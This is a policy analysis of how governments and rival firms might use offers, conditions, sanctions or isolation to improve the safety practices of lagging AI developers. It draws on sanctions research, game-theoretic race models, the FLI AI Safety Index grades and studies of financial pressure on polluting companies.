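# Conditional Engagement and Isolation as Ways to Influence AI Developers with Weak Safety Practices

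## What is being compared, and which developers are laggards?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence differ widely in how hard they test their systems, how much they disclose and what they promise to do if a system turns out to be dangerous. A laggard is a developer or state whose AI safety practices are clearly weaker than those of the leading developers, whatever its technical capability. Governments, rival companies and safety researchers would like laggards to improve. Broadly, they can offer a laggard something it wants, with or without conditions, or they can shut it out. Foreign-policy scholars have argued for decades over the same choice in how to treat hostile states, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. The sender is the party that makes the offer or applies the pressure, and the target is the party it hopes to influence.

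### Four strategies

The word "engagement" became popular in the early 1980s, during the dispute over the Reagan administration's "constructive engagement" with apartheid South Africa, and people have used it loosely ever since. Haass and O'Sullivan, in *Terms of Engagement* (2000), pointed out that a country engages nearly everyone simply by dealing with them, so the word has to mean more than not isolating. They reserved the term for strategies that depend significantly on positive incentives, and they distinguished negotiated exchanges from benefits given without expecting a specific act in return.

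In AI, unconditional engagement means granting a developer access without requiring anything in return, hoping that contact will improve its safety practices. A government testing institute would be doing this if it evaluated the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek for free and shared the results with it without conditions.

Conditional engagement grants access in exchange for stated safety practices and withdraws it if they lapse. The admission rules of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable systems, are close to this. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must show that they can build or deploy such systems at scale, and must also document a track record on safety.

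Exclusion with terms of return means withholding access while publishing the steps that would restore it. *Engaging Problem Countries* (O'Sullivan and Haass, 2000) recommends that every law or order imposing a sanction also list the specific actions that would end it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), faced a similar kind of exclusion. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, after people used it to make sexually explicit images of women and children without consent (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). Both restored access within weeks, Malaysia after the company had taken preventive measures and Indonesia conditionally and under supervision (Euronews, *Indonesia allows Grok back online as Elon Musk vows for service improvements*, 2026). An Indonesian official told Marketing-Interactive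 that the ministry would reimpose the ban if it found violations. Malaysia's regulators had met representatives of Musk's platform X, which carries Grok, so the terms may have come more from negotiation than from any published list.

Isolation means withholding access from a developer without stating what it could do to regain it. For example, a leading developer would be isolating Chinese companies if it barred all of them from its models regardless of their safety practices.

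In practice senders mix these strategies, and lifting a penalty often serves as the reward in a bargain. Conditional engagement and exclusion with terms of return can require the same safety practices, but under conditional engagement the target starts with access it could lose, while an excluded target has to meet the terms to gain access.

### Two aims

A sender may want to change the target's behaviour or reduce its capabilities. The second aim is capability denial: withholding technology to limit what the target can build, whether or not its conduct changes. Research on sanctions makes nearly the same distinction. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk distinguish sanctions that coerce a change in behaviour from sanctions that constrain a target's ability to act, and add a third purpose, signalling a norm to the target and to onlookers. They argue that evaluators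 should score a sanction separately on each purpose.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that United Nations targeted sanctions succeeded 10% of the time when meant to coerce and 27% of the time when meant to constrain or signal. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, the underlying database covers 63 episodes from 23 country regimes between 1991 and 2014. Many of these involve wars and armed groups, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen to a software company. But the gap between them shows that a single verdict on whether sanctions work can mislead.

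Suppose a government stops a laggard from buying advanced chips. The laggard trains smaller models, and trains them later. Its testing and disclosure stay the same, or get worse because safety tests also need computing power. The policy has limited the laggard's capabilities without improving its conduct. Now suppose the government sells the chips on condition that outsiders test each new model, and the laggard complies. Its conduct improves, but it can also build stronger systems than before. Haass and O'Sullivan similarly warned that almost any economic incentive offered to a state frees up resources that its regime can spend on things the sender dislikes.

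The aims also conflict in export controls on chips. A sender that wants better conduct must be ready to supply the chips once conduct improves, but one that wants a weaker rival has no reason to supply them at all. A target that suspects the sender wants to weaken it has little reason to spend money on safety.

### The levers, and who holds them

A lever is something the target wants and the sender can grant or withhold. Six matter most for AI developers.

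| Lever | Who holds it | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Government AI institutes, independent testing companies, academic researchers | Expertise, early warning of faults, credibility with customers |
| Chips and cloud computing | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments that license exports | The means to train and run models |
| Model access | Leading developers, and governments that can restrict them | Use of a stronger model for research, products or defence |
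| Contracts | Government departments, large corporate buyers | Revenue and standing |
| Market access | National regulators, courts, app stores | Users |
| Membership of forums | The existing members | Shared safety information and a seat where companies discuss standards |

These levers differ in how easily a sender can take back what it has given. A chip stays with the buyer once shipped, while a cloud company can close an account the same day. For this reason, Haass and O'Sullivan thought one-off transfers were a poor way to secure lasting good behaviour, and preferred benefits that continue only as long as the relationship does.

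Ownership of the levers is also less clear than the table suggests. Leading developers decide who uses their models, but the US government intervened in mid-2026. It ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release, and asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the public launch (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Not every holder of a lever uses it to promote safety. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract after refusing over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

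Chinese authorities have the most leverage over Chinese developers. National regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspend its service, remove its app from stores or revoke its licence. Local governments can withdraw subsidies, tax benefits and vouchers for computing power. No Western party has comparable leverage over a company whose customers are mostly in China. When several parties have the same kind of leverage, each weakens that of the others. O'Sullivan and Haass urged Washington to consult its allies closely, since any of them might offer a target similar benefits and demand nothing in return.

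### Who lags

The most detailed public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer edition appeared in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on an absolute scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and chose how to weight the indicators within each domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

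| Developer | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | C- | No |
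| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | No |

xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France all fail. But the line between a fail and a D- means little. A D- starts at 0.7 on the usual American scale, and xAI missed it by 0.05. The widest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. The next widest is 0.44, between Meta and Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. It therefore makes more sense to divide the companies into three leaders, five laggards and Meta in between. Meta has climbed from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition.

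The laggards also have different weaknesses. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework, which is a policy on how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. xAI has published one, and it outscores Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on frameworks and on risk assessment. xAI is a laggard because of its record of harm and its failing grades in governance and existential safety.

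The Future of Life Institute bases its ranking mainly on public documents and concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot check most company claims, and it does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Four companies did not answer the survey. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company that does not answer loses credit on that indicator as well as the chance to supply evidence. The effect on its overall score may be small, though, since Z.ai answered, Alibaba Cloud did not, and their scores were 0.01 apart.

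The publisher's position also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its worries. This shows in the choice of indicators, one of which records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a political position more than a safety practice. Such choices probably lower everyone's marks, but they seem less likely to explain a gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral, given that Mistral has published no framework.

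Other measures look at how models behave. They may not identify the same laggards, because a company whose models reliably refuse harmful requests could still have no plan for a model that escapes its control. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of how models act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, did worst on that tracker.

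"Laggard" is also a relative term, and the leaders' own safety commitments are weakening. No company scored above a C+ overall, and the best grade in existential safety was a D+. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors do. A leader can now cite laggards' conduct as grounds for relaxing its own commitments, so laggards matter beyond the products they release. The gap could also close because leaders get worse, without any laggard improving.

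### Lagging in safety and lagging in capability

A developer can trail in safety while matching the leaders technically, and vice versa. When the institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten by capability. The institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in very advanced research, and DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the cut-off. xAI trails only in safety. It was capable enough to qualify, and Hiscott and colleagues list its Grok 4.5 next to new models from OpenAI and Meta.

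Weak testing matters most when a model can do serious damage, so a careless developer at the frontier is a more pressing concern today than one further behind. The developer further behind may reach the same capabilities later, and if it releases open weights, nobody can recall them. Capability denial delays this by widening the technical gap, but it does not by itself close the safety gap. Companies are included in the index largely on the basis of capability, so it mostly leaves out less capable developers with poor safety practices.

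### Unwilling, unable or unconvinced

Developers fall behind on safety for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. An unwilling developer understands the risks and could take precautions, but judges that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. An unable developer would take them if it had the staff, computing power or authority. An unconvinced developer thinks the precautions are misguided or somebody else's job. Outsiders have to infer the reason from the developer's conduct, and more than one can apply to the same company.

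xAI looks mostly unwilling. It has money and capable models, and Musk personally backed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, which makes it hard to argue that nobody there believes in the risk. Yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and in November 2026 two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, alleging that they had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, as The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported. If this reading is right, more information will not help much. The sender has to change the calculation, by making neglect cost more or by attaching something valuable to better practice.

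Mistral is the clearest case of an unconvinced developer. The institute's reviewers called it the most dismissive of the nine about frontier risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, that businesses using its models can add the controls they need, and that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide safety in private. The complaint has some force, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is close to impossible once the weights are public. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Threatening a developer like this is likely to produce documents that nobody inside believes in. Joint testing that finds a real hazard in the developer's own model has a better chance of convincing it.

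Clear cases of inability are harder to find among the nine, partly because the index has no indicator for safety budgets. One example would be a small open-weight developer with nobody qualified to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. Free evaluations would help such a developer more than penalties would. Haass and O'Sullivan noticed that some governments are unable in another way, because they are willing to make a deal but cannot commit their own side to it. A company's safety team may be in the same position if the chief executive can overrule it.

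The three Chinese developers do not fit clearly under any of these headings. The reviewers criticised them for leaving the question of extreme risk to the government, in one case calling this "complete passivity". The companies may see it as ordinary compliance. China regulates AI services heavily, with algorithm filings, security assessments before launch and content labels, but no binding national rule yet deals explicitly with frontier risks. A company can therefore meet every legal duty and still get an F for risk assessment, as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did. A sender who wants those two companies, or DeepSeek, to test for catastrophic risks may do better to target the regulator in Beijing than the companies.

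## When does an offer or a threat change what a developer does?

An offer or a threat can change what an unwilling developer does only if the developer expects its behavior to affect how the sender treats it. Many of the problems with both strategies follow from this requirement.

### A simple condition

The condition below is an illustration, and the numbers in it describe no real company. Let V be the value of access to the target beyond its outside option, which is the best substitute it can get if the sender refuses. Let C be the cost of complying with the sender's safety terms. The chance that the target has access is q1 if it complies and q0 if it does not. Complying is then worth q1 × V − C, and not complying is worth q0 × V. The target complies if

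(q1 − q0) × V > C

The left-hand side is the incentive to comply. The table works it out for a compliance cost of 30.

| Situation | q1 | q0 | V | Incentive | Does the target comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional engagement | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Isolation | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | No |
| Conditional offer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| Conditional offer, weakly enforced | 0.9 | 0.65 | 100 | 25 | No |
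| Conditional offer, good substitute available | 0.9 | 0.3 | 40 | 24 | No |

Neither unconditional engagement nor unconditional isolation gives a developer an incentive to change, because the developer gets the same treatment whatever it does. Either might still serve another purpose, such as engagement informing an unconvinced developer or isolation limiting what a developer can build.

Weak enforcement raises q0. The sender may miss a breach, or let it pass because it wants the sales. In the fourth row, a developer that ignores the terms keeps its access about two times in three, so ignoring them is the better choice. A good substitute, such as smuggled chips or an open-weight model, lowers V. When V is 40, the gap between q1 and q0 has to exceed 0.75 for the offer to work, so the sender would need almost perfect enforcement.

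A sender that can neither tighten enforcement nor make a more valuable offer can still try to lower C, the cost of compliance, by supplying free testing or lending engineers. If C fell from 30 to 20, both of the failed offers in the table would succeed. Free evaluations can help in this way when a developer is short of staff or money.

The condition leaves a lot out. It treats compliance as all or nothing, but a developer can publish a safety framework and then ignore it. It also assumes that the target knows the two probabilities, when in practice the target has to guess them from what the sender has said and done.

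### Why a threat needs a promise

A sender can fail by making q1 too low as well as by making q0 too high. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about military strategy, that a threat can coerce only if the victim can avoid the harm by giving way. A threat therefore has to come with an assurance, spoken or not, that compliance will bring relief. Suppose a government cuts off a developer's chips completely, so that q0 is zero, and the developer thinks it has a one in four chance of getting them back if it reforms. If V is 100, the incentive is only 25, and the developer does not reform even though enforcement is perfect.

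Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength and needs no cooperation. In his example, authorities who use prison to keep criminals off the streets succeed by locking up many of them, but if they use it to deter crime, they succeed when they have to lock up few. Capability denial resembles brute force because it can succeed without the developer's cooperation.

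Getting someone to act is also harder than keeping them from acting. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, called the first "compellence" and the second "deterrence." A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the line the opponent must not cross is often obvious. A compellent threat needs a deadline, a statement of how much compliance is enough, and some reason to believe that the sender will not make further demands. It is difficult for the sender to prove this last point in advance without a long record of keeping its word.

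Most demands on laggards are compellent, since they ask for testing, disclosure or staff that the developer does not have yet. "Take safety seriously" is the kind of open-ended demand that Schelling warned about. A demand to let an outside laboratory test each new model for four weeks before release avoids this problem because it specifies what the developer must do and when.

Schelling described one case in which nearly everything favoured the sender. In June 1945 French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and argument had failed to get them out. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left, and the threat worked. The French depended entirely on those supplies, so they had no outside option. They also knew exactly what Truman wanted, and he could easily see whether they had done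 it.

AI developers are rarely in such a weak position, and good safety practice has to continue, unlike leaving a valley, which is done once. Schelling noted that when compliance takes time, the sender must either hold some pledge or be able to resume the pressure. A cloud provider can resume pressure more easily than a chip seller can, unless the developer needs more chips.

### How rewards differ from punishments

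Under the compliance condition, gaining 100 for good conduct is equivalent to losing 100 for bad conduct. The political scientist David Baldwin thought the difference mattered, and in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) he defined rewards and punishments by what the target expects when the sender tries to influence it. By this definition, a $100 bonus is a punishment for a man who was counting on $200. Similarly, a developer that has bought chips freely for years will see new safety conditions as a threat, while one that has had no chips would see the same conditions as an offer. Expectations also change over time, so a developer that receives a reward every year comes to expect it, and stopping it becomes a penalty.

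A promised reward also costs the sender money when the target complies, while a threat costs money when the target refuses and the sender has to carry it out. Baldwin concluded that threats suit cases where most targets would comply anyway. Governments can enforce the law by punishment because punishing the few who break it is much cheaper than paying the many who obey. By this logic, once most developers have adopted a safety practice, penalizing the holdouts is cheaper than rewarding everyone who complies. If almost nobody has adopted the practice, the sender would have to carry out its threats against nearly everyone, so rewards look better.

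Someone known for buying off opponents gives other people a reason to become opponents. Baldwin mentioned the suggestion, perhaps made in jest, that poor countries had an incentive to keep a Communist threat alive in order to qualify for American aid. Several leading AI developers wrote safety frameworks without any such payment. If a government now gave chips or a contract to a developer that had not written one, the next developer would have good reason to wait for an offer. A sender can avoid most of this problem by giving the same benefit to every developer that meets the standard, including those that met it long ago, but it then pays for a lot of conduct that would have happened anyway.

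Compliance is easier to monitor under an offer of reward than under a threat, because a developer facing a penalty gains by hiding its failures, while one seeking a reward gains by providing evidence of compliance. Baldwin cautioned that this evidence may be false, so whoever offers the reward still needs a way to check it. The advantage of rewards is probably larger in AI than in most fields, because outsiders can see little of what a developer does before release. But safety reports are easier to falsify than customs records.

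Baldwin also expected punishment to produce resistance and to harm cooperation on other subjects, both at the time and later. He listed fourteen such differences and described them as tentative hypotheses based on deduction, intuition and borrowing from other disciplines. A sender can use them to decide what to look for, but they are not findings about how states or companies behave.

### When developers are racing each other

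So far C has been a fixed number, but in a competitive industry it depends on what rivals do, because a rival may release first while a developer is still testing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early account of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI. They wrote that customers, liability law and regulation push companies in most industries to make safe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI companies, partly because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model and partly because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Each company might then prefer that every company be careful, but still not want to be careful if its rivals are not.

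Askell and colleagues thought developers were more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, have a lot to gain together, lose little if a rival fails to reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and would all suffer if everyone cheated. Their proposals included joint research, more outside oversight and incentives for meeting safety standards. They conceded that being first might not matter much, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. But several leading developers have since made their own safety pledges depend on what competitors do, which suggests that falling behind does matter to them.

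*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a sender should reward or punish developers in such a race. Two developers compete over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. They share a small benefit each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a large prize, or they split it if they tie. A developer that has ignored safety throughout suffers a disaster with probability p and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

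When the prize is large enough, only speed and risk determine whether two developers do better as a pair by being safe. Two safe developers share the prize at speed 1. Two unsafe developers share it at speed s, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair if 1 > s(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.

The risk has to be higher than that for safety to spread by imitation. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Adding up the payoffs from both encounters shows that safety spreads only if 0.5 > 1.5 × s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the earlier threshold is 0.33 and this one is 0.78.

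| Chance of disaster | Better for both developers | What spreads without incentives | Effect of punishing unsafe developers | Effect of rewarding safe developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can slow development needlessly | No harm |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Reduces unsafe development, even when fairly inefficient | Reduces it if the reward gives much more speed than it costs |
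| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | No change needed | No change needed |

Han and colleagues tested simple reciprocity on the problem in the middle row by adding developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, but the outcome did not improve. So they introduced punishers and rewarders, which always play safe and give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. Punishers slow down a rival that has just been unsafe, and rewarders speed up one that has just been safe.

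Punishment helps even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival, and it helps most when it is severe. A punishment that stops the rival completely makes safe development prevail across the whole middle range, even though it also stops the punisher's own development. A reward improves on doing nothing only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the rewarder. For example, when a rewarder gives up one unit of speed to add two to a safe rival, the formula puts the upper threshold at about 0.56 instead of 0.78. Even then, rewarders stay rare, because a safe developer that accepts help and gives none does better.

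When the chance of disaster is low, the extra speed is worth the risk to both developers, but an efficient punishment still suppresses it. Rewards did not have this effect, so Han and colleagues recommended them where nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong penalties where the danger is clearly high.

That advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the reckless developer, which loses its winnings. If the public were harmed too, a smaller chance of disaster would make caution worthwhile, and fewer punishments would be needless. This matters a great deal for the risks from advanced AI that worry people most.

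The incentives in the model also differ from the ones a sender would usually consider. The rewards go to developers that are already safe, which is more like helping an unsafe developer's competitors than making that developer an offer. The unsafe developers in the model never reform under pressure. Punishment slows them down, so they earn less and others stop copying them. This is closer to capability denial than to a threat that changes the target's mind. Finally, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of work in this area, notes that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes everything, although several AI systems might well prosper side by side. If so, finishing first would be worth less, and developers would be less tempted to cut corners.

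### Can pressure make a laggard worse?

If a developer cuts corners because it fears losing, a sanction that puts it further behind might lead it to cut more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an AI race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose to move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback, and unsafe choices made this more likely, up to a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

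The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Looking further into the data from 338 players, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to play more safely when ahead and less safely when behind. The evidence on the opponent's last move is fairly strong, but the evidence on race position is weaker, because the effect is only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). No player faced a sanction, so the experiment gives a reason to worry about pressure but does not test its effects.

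Finance provides much more data. Many investors who care about the climate avoid polluting companies, which should make it more expensive for those companies to raise money. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) studied what companies do when their cost of capital changes. Using data from 2002 to 2020, they measured greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue, counting both direct emissions and those from purchased energy. They called the dirtiest fifth of companies "brown" and the cleanest fifth "green". The average brown company emitted 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the average green one.

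Brown companies emitted more per dollar of revenue when money was tight and less when it was plentiful. After a year in which its shares returned 10%, the average brown company cut its emissions by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue. After a shock that put it among the most financially distressed tenth of companies, it increased them by roughly 40 to 75 tons. A rise of one percentage point in its estimated cost of capital was associated with an increase of 6.2 tons. Green companies' emissions hardly changed.

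A company's own share price is weak evidence of cause and effect, because a new chief executive might both raise the share price and clean up production. Hartzmark and Shue therefore repeated the analysis using the returns of the rest of the company's industry, and found similar results. They also used changes in investors' demand for dividends, because higher demand makes capital cheaper for companies that pay high dividends. The effects were larger after five years than after one, so they were not just a temporary result of sales falling faster than production. They reach the same conclusion in the latest version of the paper (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026).

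Brown companies' increase of 40 to 75 tons per million dollars after severe distress was roughly 8 to 15 times the green companies' average of about 5 tons, but only 3% to 6% of the brown companies' own average of around 1,300 tons.

Hartzmark and Shue's explanation is that cleaner production costs money now and pays off later. For example, a dirty project might earn 10 a year forever, while a cleaner one earns 5 in its first year and 5% more each year after that. If investors demand a 10% return, both are worth 100. If they demand 12%, the dirty project is worth 83 and the clean one 71, so a company that had no preference at 10% would now choose the dirty one.

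Financial pressure might still lead a brown company to clean up if the company expected investors to return afterwards. But Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds gave brown companies little reason to expect this. The funds avoided them about as much whether or not they had recently cut emissions, and rewarded large percentage cuts, which are easiest for companies that already emit very little. In the compliance condition, q1 and q0 were therefore almost equal. This makes the study good evidence about a penalty that companies have no clear way to end, but much weaker evidence about a penalty with published terms for lifting it.

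The pressure did not fail by every standard. A large enough rise in the cost of capital shrinks a polluting company, which lowers its total emissions even though it emits more per dollar. Chang and Hong (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Impact Trickles Down* that studies of individual companies underestimate what investors achieve by leaving, because the effects spread to other companies and other investors.

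The comparison with AI holds best for developers that are short of money and computing power. Safety research uses both now, and its benefit, like that of cleaner production, comes later if at all, so these developers will be tempted to cut it first. The comparison applies much more to a struggling open-weight developer than to xAI, which has plenty of money. It also applies more to a rise in the cost of capital than to a ban on chips, since a ban limits how much a developer can buy but doesn't otherwise affect its finances. No unit measures a model's danger the way tons measure emissions, so it would be hard to tell whether an AI developer under pressure had become worse per unit of output or had only shrunk.

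Pressure can also backfire if it falls on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a market in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for customers. Suppose they split the revenue equally and, without rules, each would add one unit of safety, giving the product a total of 2. A regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.6 units. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 1.6 alone, so the rule reduces safety from 2 to 1.6. Under simple assumptions about cost, the developer earns more than before and the specialist still makes a profit. In the same analysis, suitable standards for both companies could raise both safety and performance.

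Mistral argues that businesses using its models can add whatever controls they need, which would put the whole burden of safety on those businesses. If a buyer or regulator accepted this argument and set modest conditions only for them, Mistral could have a reason to do less about safety than it does now.

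## How often do economic sanctions change a target's behaviour?

Governments have threatened or imposed economic sanctions on one another more than a thousand times since 1945. Political scientists' estimates of how often the target gave way range from about 4% to 56% of cases, mostly because they define cases and successes differently.

### What counts as a success

Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott published the first large collection of sanctions cases in 1985, and they and their co-authors have extended it several times since. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) describe its scoring method in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*. Coders give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got the policy it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more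 as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both. If the target did everything the sender demanded but the sanctions made no significant difference, the case scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure.

Later editions of the collection put the success rate at 34%, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 115 of the same cases and counted only five as successes, or about 4%. He thought military force rather than sanctions had settled many of the others. Judging how much sanctions contributed means guessing what the target would have done without them, and reasonable people can disagree about that in almost any case.

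The main alternative to Hufbauer's collection is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, or TIES. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its 1,412 cases, in each of which one or more states tried to change the policy of a single target state. In 567 of them, the sender only threatened sanctions. Nearly half the cases are pure trade disputes. Coders record whether the target gave in, the two sides settled, the sender gave up or there was a stalemate, but they do not score how much the sanctions contributed to the outcome.

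| Definition of success in TIES | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gave in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| Sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |
| Target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |

The lower percentages count every unfinished or untraceable case as a failure, so they understate success if some of those cases ended well for the sender. The higher percentages leave those cases out, which overstates success if coders tend to lose track of disputes when nothing comes of them. The bottom row also overstates success because it includes settlements, in which the sender usually gives something up too.

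On the stricter definition, the target makes at least a partial concession in roughly a third of TIES cases. That is well above the 10% that Biersteker and van Bergeijk reported for coercive United Nations sanctions. The difference is probably partly because many TIES cases are disputes over tariffs and market access, where the sender asks for less.

### Why imposed sanctions look weaker than they are

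Success rates also depend on the stage at which counting starts. Suppose 100 governments would each like to do something that a powerful sender has promised to punish. Thirty expect to be punished and would end up worse off, so they never start. The other 70 go ahead, and the sender threatens them. Twenty back down at once, and the sender imposes sanctions on the remaining 50. Ten of these had assumed the sender was bluffing, and they give in when the sanctions arrive. The last 40 had decided from the beginning that their goal was worth being sanctioned for, so they carry on.

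| What a researcher counts | Gave way | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed sanctions only | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Threats and imposed sanctions | 30 | 70 | 43% |
| Every government that wanted to go ahead | 60 | 100 | 60% |

These invented numbers show how one policy can have three success rates. Targets that would yield to sanctions tend to yield before the sanctions begin, so the sender imposes them mostly on targets that are unlikely to yield. Researchers call this a selection effect. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that studies of imposed sanctions had therefore missed much of the influence of economic pressure, which works through threats that the sender never has to carry out. The sender also loses less when the threat alone succeeds.

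The record supports Drezner only in part. Of the 576 concessions and settlements in TIES, 262 came at the threat stage, and a study that began with imposed sanctions would have missed them. But *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) followed 625 threats from TIES through each step, and under the strict definition of success, threats worked less often than imposed sanctions. 134 targets (21%) gave in to the threat. Senders then imposed sanctions on 285 of the 491 that had refused, and 93 of those targets (33%) gave in.

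The second rate is well above zero, so evidently many targets refuse at first and yield later. They have some reason to wait, because in 206 of the 491 cases, or 42%, the target refused and the sender never imposed the sanctions. In the compliance condition from the previous section, this means a high q0, the chance of keeping access without complying.

The part of the argument about the thirty governments that never started is the hardest to check. A government deterred by the threat looks the same as one that was never interested, so defenders of any failing policy can claim that it deterred someone. Morgan and colleagues left most standing threats out of TIES for this reason. American law threatens sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear device, and counting every state that does neither as a success would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. A researcher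 who credits sanctions with deterrence has to show that the states with the most to lose were the ones that held back.

### What goes with success

Dozens of studies have tried to explain why some sanctions work, and their findings often conflict. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, suspected that the results depended on which other factors each researcher had included in the regression. They took 18 factors from earlier work and ran a regression for every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all, using an earlier release of the TIES dataset.

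Sanctions and threats were more likely to succeed when they went through an international institution and when they meant heavy economic costs for the target. These were the only two factors associated with success regardless of which other variables the analysis included. Having several senders made no consistent difference once the analysis controlled for other factors. Morgan and colleagues found that joint sanctions worked more often than those of a single state (51% against 31%), but their simple comparison did not separate coalitions backed by an institution from those without one. An institution may help by stopping members from quietly selling to the target.

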